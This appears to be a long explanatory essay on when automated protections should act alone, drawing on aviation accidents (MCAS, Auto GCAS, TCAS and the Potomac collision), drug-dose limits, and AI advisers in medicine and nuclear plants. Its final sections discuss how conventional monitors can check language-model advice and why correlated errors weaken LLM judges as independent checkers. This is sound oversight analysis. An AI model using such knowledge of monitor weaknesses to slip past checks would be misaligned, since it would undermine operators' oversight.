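A system that enforces hard limits can respond to bad data with a manoeuvre that the pilot cannot immediately stop. In October 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent false readings of the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The flight computers reacted as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down twice. The captain pulled back on his stick, but the aircraft did not respond at first. The manoeuvres injured 119 people, 12 of them seriously.

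The A330 had three such units, and its computers should have rejected the false readings. A majority vote among sensors can fail too. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in the same position, so the computers used their readings and rejected those of the one working sensor. The aircraft descended about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control. They had to keep pulling back on the sidestick to stay level until they switched off part of the air-data system, which also turned off the protection.

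Pilots can override the computer on both Airbus and Boeing aircraft, but Airbus pilots have to work out which switch to use, while Boeing pilots only have to pull harder. An easy override matters most when there is little time, which is also when a panicked operator is most likely to misuse it.

### MCAS and the single sensor

Boeing did not follow its own principle when it designed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) for the 737 MAX. The MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, so they tend to lift the nose further when the angle of attack is already high. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

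MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots countered these commands more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

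Pulling back on the control column stops automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, but Boeing bypassed that cutout for MCAS. Pilots could still stop the system with two switches, and a crew had done so on the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. However, Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so crews had to recognise the problem from its symptoms while dealing with several other warnings.

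Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Congressional investigators later found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing had relied on pilots to correct the machine's mistakes without giving them enough time or information to do so.

The redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. The old MCAS was simple and worked as specified. Besides being simple, a protective function needs a way to detect bad data and a limit on the harm it can do when it is wrong.

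### Waiting until a pilot would have acted

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in American fighter aircraft is a well-designed example of a machine that acts without asking. It takes control to stop a pilot from flying into the ground. Such crashes account for 75 percent of deaths in the F-16, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which led much of the work.

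Fighters had ground-collision warnings long before Auto GCAS, but a warning helps only a pilot who can respond. Hard turns can drain blood from the brain and make a pilot pass out. Pilots can also lose track of which way is up, or concentrate so hard on a target that they do not notice an alarm.

Warnings also have to come early, which makes them a nuisance. If an aircraft is diving at speed v and angle θ, and the pilot pulls n g to level out, the height it loses is roughly:

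height lost = v² × (1 − cos θ) ÷ ((n − 1) × g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A fighter diving at 500 knots and 30 degrees loses about 740 feet in a 5 g pull-up. It is also falling 422 feet every second, so a warning that gives the pilot three seconds to notice, judge and act must sound at about 2,000 feet. A pilot who plans to pull out at 1,500 feet would hear it on every practice dive.

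Auto GCAS avoids this problem by waiting. It uses satellite navigation and a digital terrain map to continuously predict the path the aircraft would take if it began an automatic recovery. When that path touches the terrain profile, which includes a safety margin, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls about 5 g until it is clear of the ground, according to Edwards Air Force Base, which tested the system. In the example, the recovery would begin not far above 740 feet. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then, so the system seldom interferes with deliberate flying.

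The developers ranked their requirements in an unusual order: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, then prevent collisions. They chose this order because pilots can override the system and would switch it off, and lose its protection, if it often spoiled their manoeuvres.

In testing that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS performed 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. The Air Force began using it in F-16s in 2014 and in F-35s in 2019. In one case, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn and his F-16 dived towards the ground. His instructor, flying nearby, shouted at him over the radio to recover, and the system pulled the aircraft out of the dive.

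AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Nobody can be certain that a particular pilot would have crashed without it, but the system waits until the pilot has little time left to recover unaided, so these figures are more credible than they would be for a system that intervened early. AFRL's estimate that the system can prevent 98 percent of such accidents is less certain because it is a projection and depends on accurate terrain data and a working position signal.

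The system also influenced the case for independent monitors. In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog trace the ASTM standard on runtime assurance back to this system. In the standard's terms, the pilot is the complex function, the collision prediction is the monitor, and the automatic pull-up is the backup action.

### A time budget for deciding who acts

These cases suggest a way to decide whether a system should ask a person or act by itself. The first step is to find how much time would be left over if it asked:

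slack = time until the limit − time for the person to respond − time for the action to work

A person needs time to notice the problem, decide what to do and start doing it. If there is time to spare, the system can ask first, and the decision benefits from anything the person knows that the sensors don't detect. The accident will happen if the system asks when there is too little time for the person to respond.

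At Überlingen, the advisories sounded 36 seconds before the collision. TCAS II aims for a vertical gap of about 600 feet at that altitude. Michalski and Drozdowski give the standard assumptions that a pilot takes 5 seconds to respond and that a level aircraft then needs 3.1 seconds to reach the required climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute.

The climbing aircraft gains about 39 feet while it builds up speed, and needs another 22.4 seconds to gain the other 561. If the Tupolev had climbed while the Boeing stayed level, the slack would have been:

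36 − 5 − (3.1 + 22.4) = 5.5 seconds

If both crews had followed their advisories, each aircraft would have needed to cover only 300 feet, and the slack would have been about 17.5 seconds.

The crews therefore had enough time to obey the advice, but very little to discuss it. The controller's first message to the Tupolev lasted almost eight seconds, longer than the spare time available if only one aircraft manoeuvred. This is the case for leaving the manoeuvre to the pilot but deciding in advance which instruction to follow. The precedence rule removes most of the time needed for judgement, and an autopilot that flies the advisory removes most of the remaining response time.

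The result depends heavily on the assumed response time. If the pilot took 12 seconds instead of 5, the 5.5 seconds of slack would become a shortfall of 1.5 seconds. Designers should use measured times for slow responders, including people who are tired or dealing with several alarms, rather than the time a procedure allows. Boeing's own simulator test contradicted the four-second response time it assumed for MCAS.

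A negative slack does not by itself justify automatic action, since the machine may be wrong. The second step is to compare the harm it prevents with the harm it causes. Acting automatically is better if:

(a − b) × H > f × W

- a is the share of real emergencies in which the person would fail to act in time.
- b is the share in which the machine would fail.
- H is the harm if the limit is crossed.
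- f is the number of wrong automatic actions for each real emergency.
- W is the average harm done by a wrong action.

Suppose the person would fail in 30 percent of emergencies and the machine in 5 percent, and the machine acts wrongly ten times for every real emergency. Automatic action is then worthwhile only if a wrong action does less than one-fortieth of the harm of crossing the limit. Auto GCAS can easily meet this test, because an unnecessary pull-up usually takes up only a few seconds of a training flight. The original MCAS could not, because a wrong action could destroy the aircraft. With the same failure rates, if a wrong action is as harmful as the accident it is meant to prevent, the machine would have to act wrongly less than once for every four real emergencies.

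Designers can lower W by making the automatic action brief, limited in strength and easy to reverse. If people are too slow and the machine is too dangerous when wrong, the designer has to create more time. For example, a plant can run further from its limits or change its output more slowly, and an airline can keep its aircraft further apart.

Most AI advisers work on decisions where the slack is minutes or hours, so time pressure is no reason to let them act alone. Operators may still automate for convenience, as Google's did with data-centre cooling, but they should not claim that safety required it. Where the slack is negative, the cases support giving the power to act to a small protective function with its own checked sensors. The AI adviser can still make recommendations, but without the authority to carry them out.

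## Whether the right limits can be written down

Each of these designs depends on limits that somebody set beforehand, whether a monitor, a pilot or an autopilot makes the final decision. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Safety Envelopes and Operational Limits Assumptions* (2022) distinguishes written limits from the real boundary, beyond which a crew has little chance of recovering. For example, a procedure may let an aircraft turn off the runway at up to 30 knots. That limit is too loose on ice, where the pilots might lose directional control at 20 knots, and too tight on a dry exit built for fast turn-offs, where they could keep control up to 45.

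Written limits can be wrong because the people who set them planned for average conditions, relied on a false assumption or left out an important variable. Sometimes nobody can tell where the real boundary is until after an accident.

### Two limits over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided at about 300 feet, half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found fault with two limits.

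The first was the helicopter route's ceiling of 200 feet above sea level, which passed beneath the path of jets landing on one of the runways. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), some helicopter operators believed that staying under the ceiling kept them clear of those jets, but the FAA had not designed the route to do that. The crew was also flying above the ceiling. In the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the investigators blame this partly on the Army, which had not ensured that its pilots knew how far off their altimeters could be.

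The second limit was in the jet's TCAS II, which worked as its designers intended. It issued a "Traffic, traffic" alert 19 seconds before the collision but no instruction to climb, because the jet was already below the altitude cutoff for resolution advisories. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), gives this cutoff as nominally 1,000 feet, but in practice 900 feet for a descending aircraft and 1,100 feet for a climbing one.

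The crew had learned not to manoeuvre in response to a traffic advisory alone, and this one did not indicate where to look. They were also busy turning at low altitude towards a short runway in gusty wind. Investigators had two other crews fly the approach in a simulator with the same alert. One crew rated the workload 7 out of 10, a level they considered intolerable. The NTSB asked five of the airline's pilots at what altitude resolution advisories stop, and only one knew.

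### Why the advice stops near the ground

Engineers set the altitude cutoff to prevent nuisance alerts. Early transponders could not report whether an aircraft was in the air or on the ground, so a landing crew could receive an advisory about an aircraft waiting to take off. An unnecessary "Climb" advisory at 400 feet makes a crew abandon a landing and sends them into airspace where the controller may have put another aircraft.

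Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody lowered the cutoff. The newer ACAS Xa kept it too because, according to the aviation news site The Air Current, its designers wanted the system to match what crews already knew. A limit that made sense for the equipment of the 1980s therefore still applies to equipment with much better data.

### What other systems would have done

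The NTSB asked MIT Lincoln Laboratory to simulate the encounter with different equipment. For each set-up, the laboratory ran at least 100 versions with varying sensor errors and counted near mid-air collisions.

| Equipment | Effect on the risk of a near mid-air collision |
|---|---|
| TCAS II, with advisories allowed down to 300 feet | More than 65% lower |
| ACAS Xa, with advisories allowed down to 300 feet | More than 90% lower |
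| ACAS Xr (a version for helicopters, still in development) on the Black Hawk, TCAS II unchanged on the jet | More than 50% lower |

With its present cutoff, ACAS Xa would have given the traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier but still no resolution advisory telling the pilots what to do. Most of the benefit therefore came from moving the limit rather than from improving the adviser.

The simulations assume that pilots follow every resolution advisory within five seconds. The Air Current reports an FAA estimate that 65 percent of pilots comply with advisories to climb, and that compliance drops significantly near the ground. If 65 percent complied and the rest gained nothing, the 90 percent reduction would shrink to about 59 percent.

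The NTSB also simulated a cockpit traffic display that uses ADS-B In. Most aircraft already broadcast their satellite-derived position about once a second through ADS-B Out, and ADS-B In equipment receives those broadcasts. The Black Hawk was not broadcasting, but ground stations could have relayed its radar position to the jet.

With such a display, the jet's crew would have heard "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" 59 seconds before the collision, and a second alert at 35 seconds. The FAA estimates that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to recognise an approaching aircraft as a threat, decide what to do and move out of the way. The crew would therefore have had about 46.5 seconds after the first alert to find the helicopter, instead of the 6.5 seconds they had after the actual alert.

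These alerts would have shown the crew where to look but not what to do. The FAA does not intend such displays for avoiding collisions unless it has certified them for that purpose. Knowing that another aircraft is nearby is also not always enough to prevent a collision. The NTSB found that the helicopter crew failed to keep the jet in sight and stay clear of it, which was their responsibility.

The helicopter crew also had tablets that could show traffic. The software could have produced an alert 48 seconds before the collision, but the crew's helmets were not connected to play it, and Army pilots said they did not look at the tablets when flying low. The software also had an altitude cutoff, giving no spoken alerts below 250 feet, and the helicopter was only 9 feet above that when the alert would have sounded.

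### Silence and nuisance alerts

Lowering the cutoff would produce more advisories, most of them probably unnecessary, and a system that alerted crews to every close pass would soon be useless. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airplanes and helicopters near Reagan National came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month, or roughly 15,000 times in all, without a collision. Over a partly overlapping period, crews within ten miles of the airport received about 15 resolution advisories a month.

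As an invented example of the trade-off, suppose that over several years, 20 low-flying aircraft near an airport are on a collision course and thousands of others pass close by safely.

| Lowest altitude for advisories | Real conflicts with an advisory | Real conflicts without one | Nuisance advisories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 feet | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 500 feet | 15 | 5 | 300 |
| 300 feet | 18 | 2 | 600 |
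| No cutoff | 20 | 0 | 1,500 |

Going from 900 to 500 feet adds 40 nuisance advisories for each extra conflict covered. Going from 300 feet to no cutoff adds 450.

The counts don't account for how pilots react. After enough false alarms, people respond slowly or not at all, which is known as alert fatigue. Suppose pilots followed 70 percent of advisories with the 900-foot cutoff but only 30 percent without it. They would then act on seven real warnings with the cutoff and six without it, so removing the cutoff would protect fewer people.

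Better data can ease the trade-off. FAA studies found that ACAS Xa issues 65 percent fewer alerts than TCAS II. If the same reduction held near the ground, ACAS Xa with a 500-foot cutoff would produce about 105 nuisance advisories in this example, nearly the same number as TCAS II with a 900-foot cutoff. However, those studies used the existing cutoff, so the effect at lower altitudes still needs to be measured.

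### What the FAA and Congress have done

The NTSB recommended that the FAA study whether it can safely lower the cutoff in ACAS Xa and, if so, require airlines to install the revised system. It also asked for ADS-B In on all aircraft that already have to broadcast their position, and for traffic advisories that include the other aircraft's direction, distance and height.

The first remedy came in March 2025, when the FAA closed the stretch of helicopter route that crossed the approach path, which did not involve the adviser. Changing the cutoff takes longer, because engineers must revise the industry standard and manufacturers must then certify new equipment. The FAA approved a standard for ACAS Xa in 2020, but when the NTSB finished its report in January 2026, no airline was using the system.

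NASA researchers have begun asking pilots about lower cutoffs. Rorie and Sadler (2026), in *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, took 12 airline and business-jet pilots through 11 imagined encounters and described a proposal to allow advisories down to 500 feet on approach and 400 feet on departure. All 12 wanted the current limits changed, as long as nuisance advisories did not rise sharply. Seven of the 11 pilots who suggested a figure for approaches chose 500 feet.

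The pilots also pointed out that, under the current rule, an advisory disappears if the aircraft descends below the cutoff while the crew is still responding to it, which can give the impression that the danger has passed. They recommended keeping an active advisory on until the conflict is over.

Rorie and Sadler acknowledge that they presented the session as a response to the Washington crash and included no nuisance alerts. The pilots therefore judged the benefit of a lower cutoff without experiencing its main drawback.

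Congress has concentrated on ADS-B In. In December 2025 the Senate passed the ROTOR Act, which would require it. In February 2026 the bill fell short of the two-thirds it needed in the House under a fast-track procedure (AIN, 2026), and House leaders turned to their own bill, the ALERT Act. A February draft would have given the FAA 180 days to evaluate a lower cutoff (House Armed Services Committee, 2026). According to a later summary by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026), the FAA would have to weigh false and nuisance alerts as well as the safety benefits. The version the House passed kept a section on the cutoff (U.S. Congress, 2026).

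The NTSB objected to the February draft because it did not require the FAA to act on the study's result. The draft only required a committee with members from industry and labour to consider the study.

On 7 December 2026, House and Senate negotiators announced a final agreement on the ROTOR Act. It requires ADS-B In by 2031 (Walsh, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, 2026) and narrows the exemption that lets military aircraft fly without broadcasting their position (Senate Commerce Committee, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*, 2026). Congress had not yet voted on the agreement when Scripps News published *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). ADS-B In would give crews earlier and clearer warnings, but it would not by itself enable the collision-avoidance system to issue instructions below 900 feet.

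### Hard and soft limits on drug doses

Hospitals face the same trade-off with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate. A "smart" pump contains a drug library, a list of drugs with dose limits chosen by the hospital. If a nurse enters a dose beyond a soft limit, the pump warns the nurse, who can confirm the dose and continue. If the dose is beyond a hard limit, the pump will not start until the nurse enters a lower one.

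Two limits are necessary because patients differ. Someone who has taken opioids for years may need a dose that would stop another patient's breathing. Suppose the usual dose of a drug is 2 to 10 milligrams an hour, with a soft limit at 12 and a hard limit at 30. If a nurse types 50 instead of 5, the pump blocks the dose. If the nurse types 20 instead of 2, the dose is also ten times too high, but the pump only gives a warning. If a small child needs 1 and the nurse types 10, the pump gives no warning unless the hospital has written separate limits for children.

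Nurses override most soft-limit warnings, and they can often bypass the library altogether. In a controlled trial of smart pumps with heart-surgery patients, published in 2005, Rothschild and colleagues found 2.41 serious medication errors per 100 patient-pump-days with the warnings on and 2.03 with them off, a difference that was not significant. They attributed the lack of benefit partly to nurses who bypassed the library or overrode its warnings.

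In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug-safety alerts in prescribing software. But Nanji and colleagues, in a 2014 study of doctors treating outpatients, judged about half of the overrides they sampled to be appropriate. A high override rate may mean that staff are careless, that the limits are too tight, or both, so a hospital has to review individual cases before it changes the limits.

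### An insulin adviser with agreed limits

Insulin dosing suits an AI adviser because doctors broadly agree on what counts as safe. For most people with diabetes, the target range for blood glucose is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre, and a level below 54 is dangerous. A sensor under the skin can measure glucose every few minutes.

In 2018, the FDA authorised one such adviser, DreaMed Advisor Pro, for people with type 1 diabetes who use an insulin pump. The software analyses glucose and pump records and recommends changes to three settings: the background insulin rate, the dose for each gram of carbohydrate, and the dose for correcting high glucose. A health professional reviews the recommendations before the patient uses them. The pump also has its own maximum background rate and maximum single dose, so a bad recommendation can take full effect only if the professional approves it and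 it falls within the pump's limits.

Nimri and colleagues tested the adviser in a randomised trial of 108 people aged 10 to 21, published in 2020. Every three weeks for six months, half received adjustments based on the software and half received them from physicians at specialist diabetes centres. The software group spent 50.2 percent of the time in the target range and the physicians' group 51.6 percent, close enough to meet the trial's criterion for the software being no worse. Time below 54 mg/dL was similar, at 1.3 and 1.0 percent. Three severe diabetes-related events occurred in the physicians' group and none in the software group, too few to show that the software was safer.

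Both groups spent about half their time outside the target range. The range is therefore a goal for the adviser, not a safety limit a monitor could enforce. A monitor that rejected every setting likely to let glucose exceed 180 would have rejected the physicians' advice too. Workable hard limits are cruder, such as a maximum dose.

### Sepsis, where doctors disagree about the limits

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can collapse. Doctors raise blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels. Too much fluid can fill the lungs, and too much vasopressor can deprive tissues of blood, but nobody has established how much of either is too much for a particular patient.

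Two large trials of fluid treatment for sepsis found little difference in deaths between patients given less fluid and those given more. In the CLOVERS trial, published in 2023, one group received about two litres less than the other in the first day. Within 90 days, 14.0 percent of the patients given less fluid and 14.9 percent of those given more had died. In the CLASSIC trial of 2022, which enrolled sicker patients, 42.3 percent died with restricted fluids and 42.1 percent with standard care. A safety monitor that enforced either approach would reject the other, which seems to work equally well.

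The best-known AI adviser for sepsis is the "AI Clinician", which Komorowski and colleagues described in 2018. They trained it by reinforcement learning on the records of about 17,000 intensive-care admissions. At each four-hour step, it chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and it received a reward if the patient survived. In records from other hospitals, deaths were lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses it recommended. It tended to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave.

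Critics, including Gottesman and colleagues in 2019, argued that old records cannot support such a strong conclusion. Doctors give more drugs to sicker patients, which can make a helpful drug look harmful, and they may act on signs that nobody wrote down. Few patients also received treatment that matched the AI's advice from start to finish. If a doctor's choice had a 50% chance of matching it at each of 18 steps, only about one patient in 262,000 would match throughout. An estimate drawn from thousands of records can therefore depend on very few patients.

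In 2022, Festor and colleagues tried to write down some limits for the AI Clinician. They worked with clinical experts to define four hazardous situations, then used past records to compare the AI's decisions with doctors' decisions in those situations. The AI made fewer hazardous decisions than doctors in three of them, with no significant difference in the fourth. Retraining it with penalties for hazardous decisions made it safer by this measure without lowering its estimated performance. So experts can agree on some decisions to rule out even when they disagree about the best treatment. But the list covers only dangers that someone thought of, and the results again came from past records.

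Later studies have been narrower. Kalimouttou and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to decide when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin. Under their rule, 87 percent of patients would have received it, while doctors gave it to 31 percent. Patients whose treatment resembled the rule were less likely to die, but this too was an analysis of records, not a randomised trial.

The strongest trial evidence for sepsis software is for alerts that prompt staff to examine a patient, and these are much easier to define than doses. The SCREEN trial, run in Saudi hospitals with about 60,000 patients, tested alerts from a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. The alerts reduced the risk of death in hospital within 90 days by about 15 percent. More complex tools are not always better, and in 2021 Wong and colleagues found that a widely used sepsis model from the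 software company Epic had raised alerts for 18 percent of hospital admissions but missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis.

### Advice at the edge of what is allowed

Even a well-chosen limit causes trouble if an adviser keeps the system right next to it. Suppose a plant must not exceed 90 °C and every degree of extra cooling costs money. An adviser told to minimise cost within the limit will recommend 90 °C. Human operators usually leave a margin out of caution. The barrier condition used in safety monitors slows the plant's approach to the limit but does not prevent it from running there.

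The plant then has no room for error. If the actual temperature varies around its target with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the target determines how often the plant breaches the limit:

| Target (°C) | Share of the time above 90 °C |
|---|---|
| 90 | 50% |
| 89 | 16% |
| 88 | 2.3% |
| 87 | 0.1% |

An adviser also needs a wider margin than its model's average error suggests, because it searches for the settings with the best predictions. Suppose ten settings would all bring the plant to 88 °C, and the model's prediction for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The lowest of the ten predictions will be about 86.5 °C on average, but the plant will still reach 88 °C if that setting is chosen. The more settings the adviser compares, the more likely it is to pick one whose temperature the model underestimates.

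The designer can build the margin into the limit, for example by giving the adviser a limit of 87 °C instead of 90 °C, or can add a penalty that rises as the plant nears 90 °C. A fixed margin is easier to check. A rising penalty lets the adviser use some of the margin when the saving is large, but somebody has to decide how large a saving justifies giving up each degree of margin.

### How margins disappear

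Margins also shrink over time. The engineer Jens Rasmussen, who helped to develop ecological interface design, explained why in a 1997 paper, *Risk management in a dynamic society*. An organisation works within three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, overloads its staff if it crosses the second, and has accidents if it crosses the third. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to work, and both pressures move the organisation away from the first two boundaries and towards the third.

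Each step can be sensible by itself. Because safe systems have several layers of protection, a shortcut that weakens one layer usually has no visible effect, and people come to treat it as normal. Rasmussen thought wider margins alone would not help for long, since the same pressures would use them up. He argued for making the boundary visible to the people who work near it and letting them learn to recognise it and recover.

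Reagan National fits this account well. The NTSB concluded that, to keep traffic moving, the air traffic system relied too much on pilots keeping each other in sight, and that the airport accepted more arrivals than controllers could sustain. Thousands of close passes without a collision made the arrangement look safe. The FAA had data on how close the aircraft came but did not use them to track the risk. The NTSB has since recommended a public database of close encounters, so that people outside the FAA can see where margins are shrinking.

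An AI adviser could speed up this drift. Operators might take years of small shortcuts to reach the edge of the safe envelope, but a cost-minimising adviser can recommend operating there on its first day. If its developers retrain it on recent operating data, it may also learn to treat the shortcuts as normal practice. When months pass without an accident, managers have a reason to loosen the limits, as Google's engineers planned to do once their cooling system had matured.

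Loosening a limit is sometimes justified. Nobody loosened the TCAS II cutoff when better equipment arrived, and it left a crew without advice. An organisation can tell whether loosening a limit would be a mistake only if it records how close the system comes to the limit, how often the limit blocks good advice, and what happens when operators override it. Somebody must also have the job of reviewing those records and the authority to tighten or loosen the limit.

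## Which engineering principles carry over to language models

An infusion pump can compare a dose with a limit because a dose is a number, but a language model gives advice in sentences, and no simple rule can determine whether a sentence is safe to follow. High-stakes engineering also relies on practices developed for more predictable machines. Engineers specify what a component must do, check it with something that fails for different reasons, test it until they know how often it fails, and review every change to it. They keep components whose reliability they cannot establish away from the controls. Nuclear plants have started using language models, which puts these practices to a practical test.

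### NIVA in US nuclear plants

In August 2026 the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, for the whole US nuclear fleet. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) helped to develop and validate it, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes IEEE Spectrum as finding that nearly all 94 US reactors had the chance to introduce AI into their operations in 2026, and that most did.

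"Operations" here mostly means paperwork. *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (World Nuclear News, 2026) describes two assistants. The Knowledge Assistant answers plain-language questions using NRC guides and technical reports, NEI guidance, INPO standards and EPRI reports. The Operating Experience Assistant searches the industry's records of past experience by meaning instead of by keyword, and users can then ask it about the results. An engineer with a sticking relief valve could ask whether other plants have had the same fault and what they did about it.

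NIVA works from documents shared across the industry. For a plant's own licensing basis, procedures, maintenance history and engineering records, Atomic Canyon offers Neutron, the platform NIVA runs on. NIVA does not operate equipment. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, does not expect AI to make decisions about plant operation in the short or long term, because of regulation and risk (IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the IEEE Spectrum report).

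NIVA's separation from plant records lowers some risks but creates another. If a user asks for the coolant pressure limit, NIVA might answer 2,735 psig, the placeholder in the NRC's template. That answer would match the document but could be wrong for the user's plant.

Plants, including those of Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors, tried the assistants for six months before the launch. World Nuclear News does not report how often the answers were wrong. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a set of slides for an NRC symposium in March, labels every screenshot as unverified output.

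### Specification

Engineers must state what a component should do before they can check it. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, identifies this requirement as a basic difficulty with AI. Developers turn to AI for tasks in which they cannot list the right response to every input, because if they could, they could write ordinary software instead. The training data then serve as the specification, and they may not match what the designer intended.

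A language model adds to the difficulty because its input and output can be almost any text. TCAS II chooses from a short list of advisories, so engineers can study each one. A language model might tell the operator of a cooling plant to "ease off the cooling while the load is low". This doesn't specify a pump, amount or time, so two operators could follow it differently, and a safety monitor has nothing to compare with the temperature limit.

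One remedy is to make the model give its advice in a fixed form that conventional software can read. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose using such models as assistants whose output other tools check wherever correctness can be defined formally. They want the interface to define the format, the permitted terms, the units, the period for which a statement holds, the evidence behind it and its uncertainty. It should also let the model report that something is unknown.

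For the cooling plant used as an example earlier, with its limit of 90 °C, the form might look like this:

| Field | The model's entry | What a conventional monitor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Coolant valve 2 | The valve exists and is in service |
| Action | Set flow | The action is on the permitted list |
| Value | 1 unit | The valve can reach this flow in one step, and the next state is recoverable |
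| Readings used | 85 °C, flow 1 | The readings match the plant's instruments |
| Expires | After one step | The operator is not acting on old advice |

The check on readings guards against a language model misreading or inventing a number, which ordinary controllers rarely do. A recommendation based on 58 °C instead of 85 °C may still sound sensible.

Adelard describes an even simpler safeguard, which is to restrict the output to a range in which every value is safe. For example, a designer could let the model choose a flow only from a range in which no setting can overheat the plant. But Adelard points out that a random number generator would also be safe under this restriction, so the developer must also show that the AI does better than a conventional alternative.

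Checking a structured form protects the operator only from unsafe values in its fields. If the model also writes a paragraph of explanation, the fields might hold the flow at 1 while the paragraph suggests that less cooling would be fine. The designer can avoid this by generating the operator's text from the checked fields, but the system then loses the free-form explanation that made a language model attractive.

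Much useful advice also contains no action to check. "The high-temperature alarm is probably a faulty sensor" breaks no limit, but an operator who believes it may do nothing while the plant overheats. To test that sentence, a monitor would have to make its own diagnosis of the plant. Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory have tried leaving the diagnosis to a separate program, PRO-AID, and using generative AI to help present its findings clearly to operators, according to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*. The language model can still distort or omit a finding, but engineers can compare its text with the program's output.

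Document assistants fall between these cases. Adelard considers it relatively straightforward to justify a system that only retrieves relevant documents, and much harder to justify one that processes or summarises them. NIVA does both. Omissions are especially hard to notice because the answer still reads fluently. Engineers can specify part of what NIVA should do, such as citing a record that exists and supports the answer, but they cannot specify in advance what a complete answer to every question would contain.

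### Independence

Checks multiply protection only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose two checkers each miss 1 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, only 0.01 percent of errors get past both, a hundredth of what one checker would miss. If half of each checker's misses are shared, about 0.5 percent get past both, so adding the second checker only halves the number of missed errors.

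For two checkers with the same miss rate p and a correlation ρ between their misses, the share that both miss is:

both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Researchers have measured this correlation for language models answering test questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 15 models from nine companies on a mixed set of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 within a company's family of models and 0.46 across families. If those correlations also held for checkers with a 1 percent miss rate, the formula would give:

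| The two checkers | Correlation | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 0.01% |
| Models from different families | 0.46 | 0.46% |
| Models from the same family | 0.53 | 0.53% |
| Identical in every miss | 1 | 1% |

Buying the second model from another company helps a little, but the pair is still 46 times worse than two independent checkers. The models in Chen's test erred more than 1 percent of the time, so the correlation could be different for very accurate checkers.

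Larger groups have the same trouble. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports on a panel of nine models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts a panel of k correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

The nine judges are worth only 2.18 independent ones. With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent.

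Chen shows why the average correlation can also be misleading. Two groups of models can have the same error rates and the same correlation between every pair, yet differ in how often all of them fail together. Chen found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, so voting among them could not have produced a correct answer to those problems. That share was more than twice what Chen's statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. An AI adviser usually has to write its answer instead of choosing one from a list. When the models had to do this in another test, of graduate-level science, they all failed on 12.7 percent of questions.

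Voting can also do worse than a single good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often missed it because the models that failed tended to choose the same wrong option.

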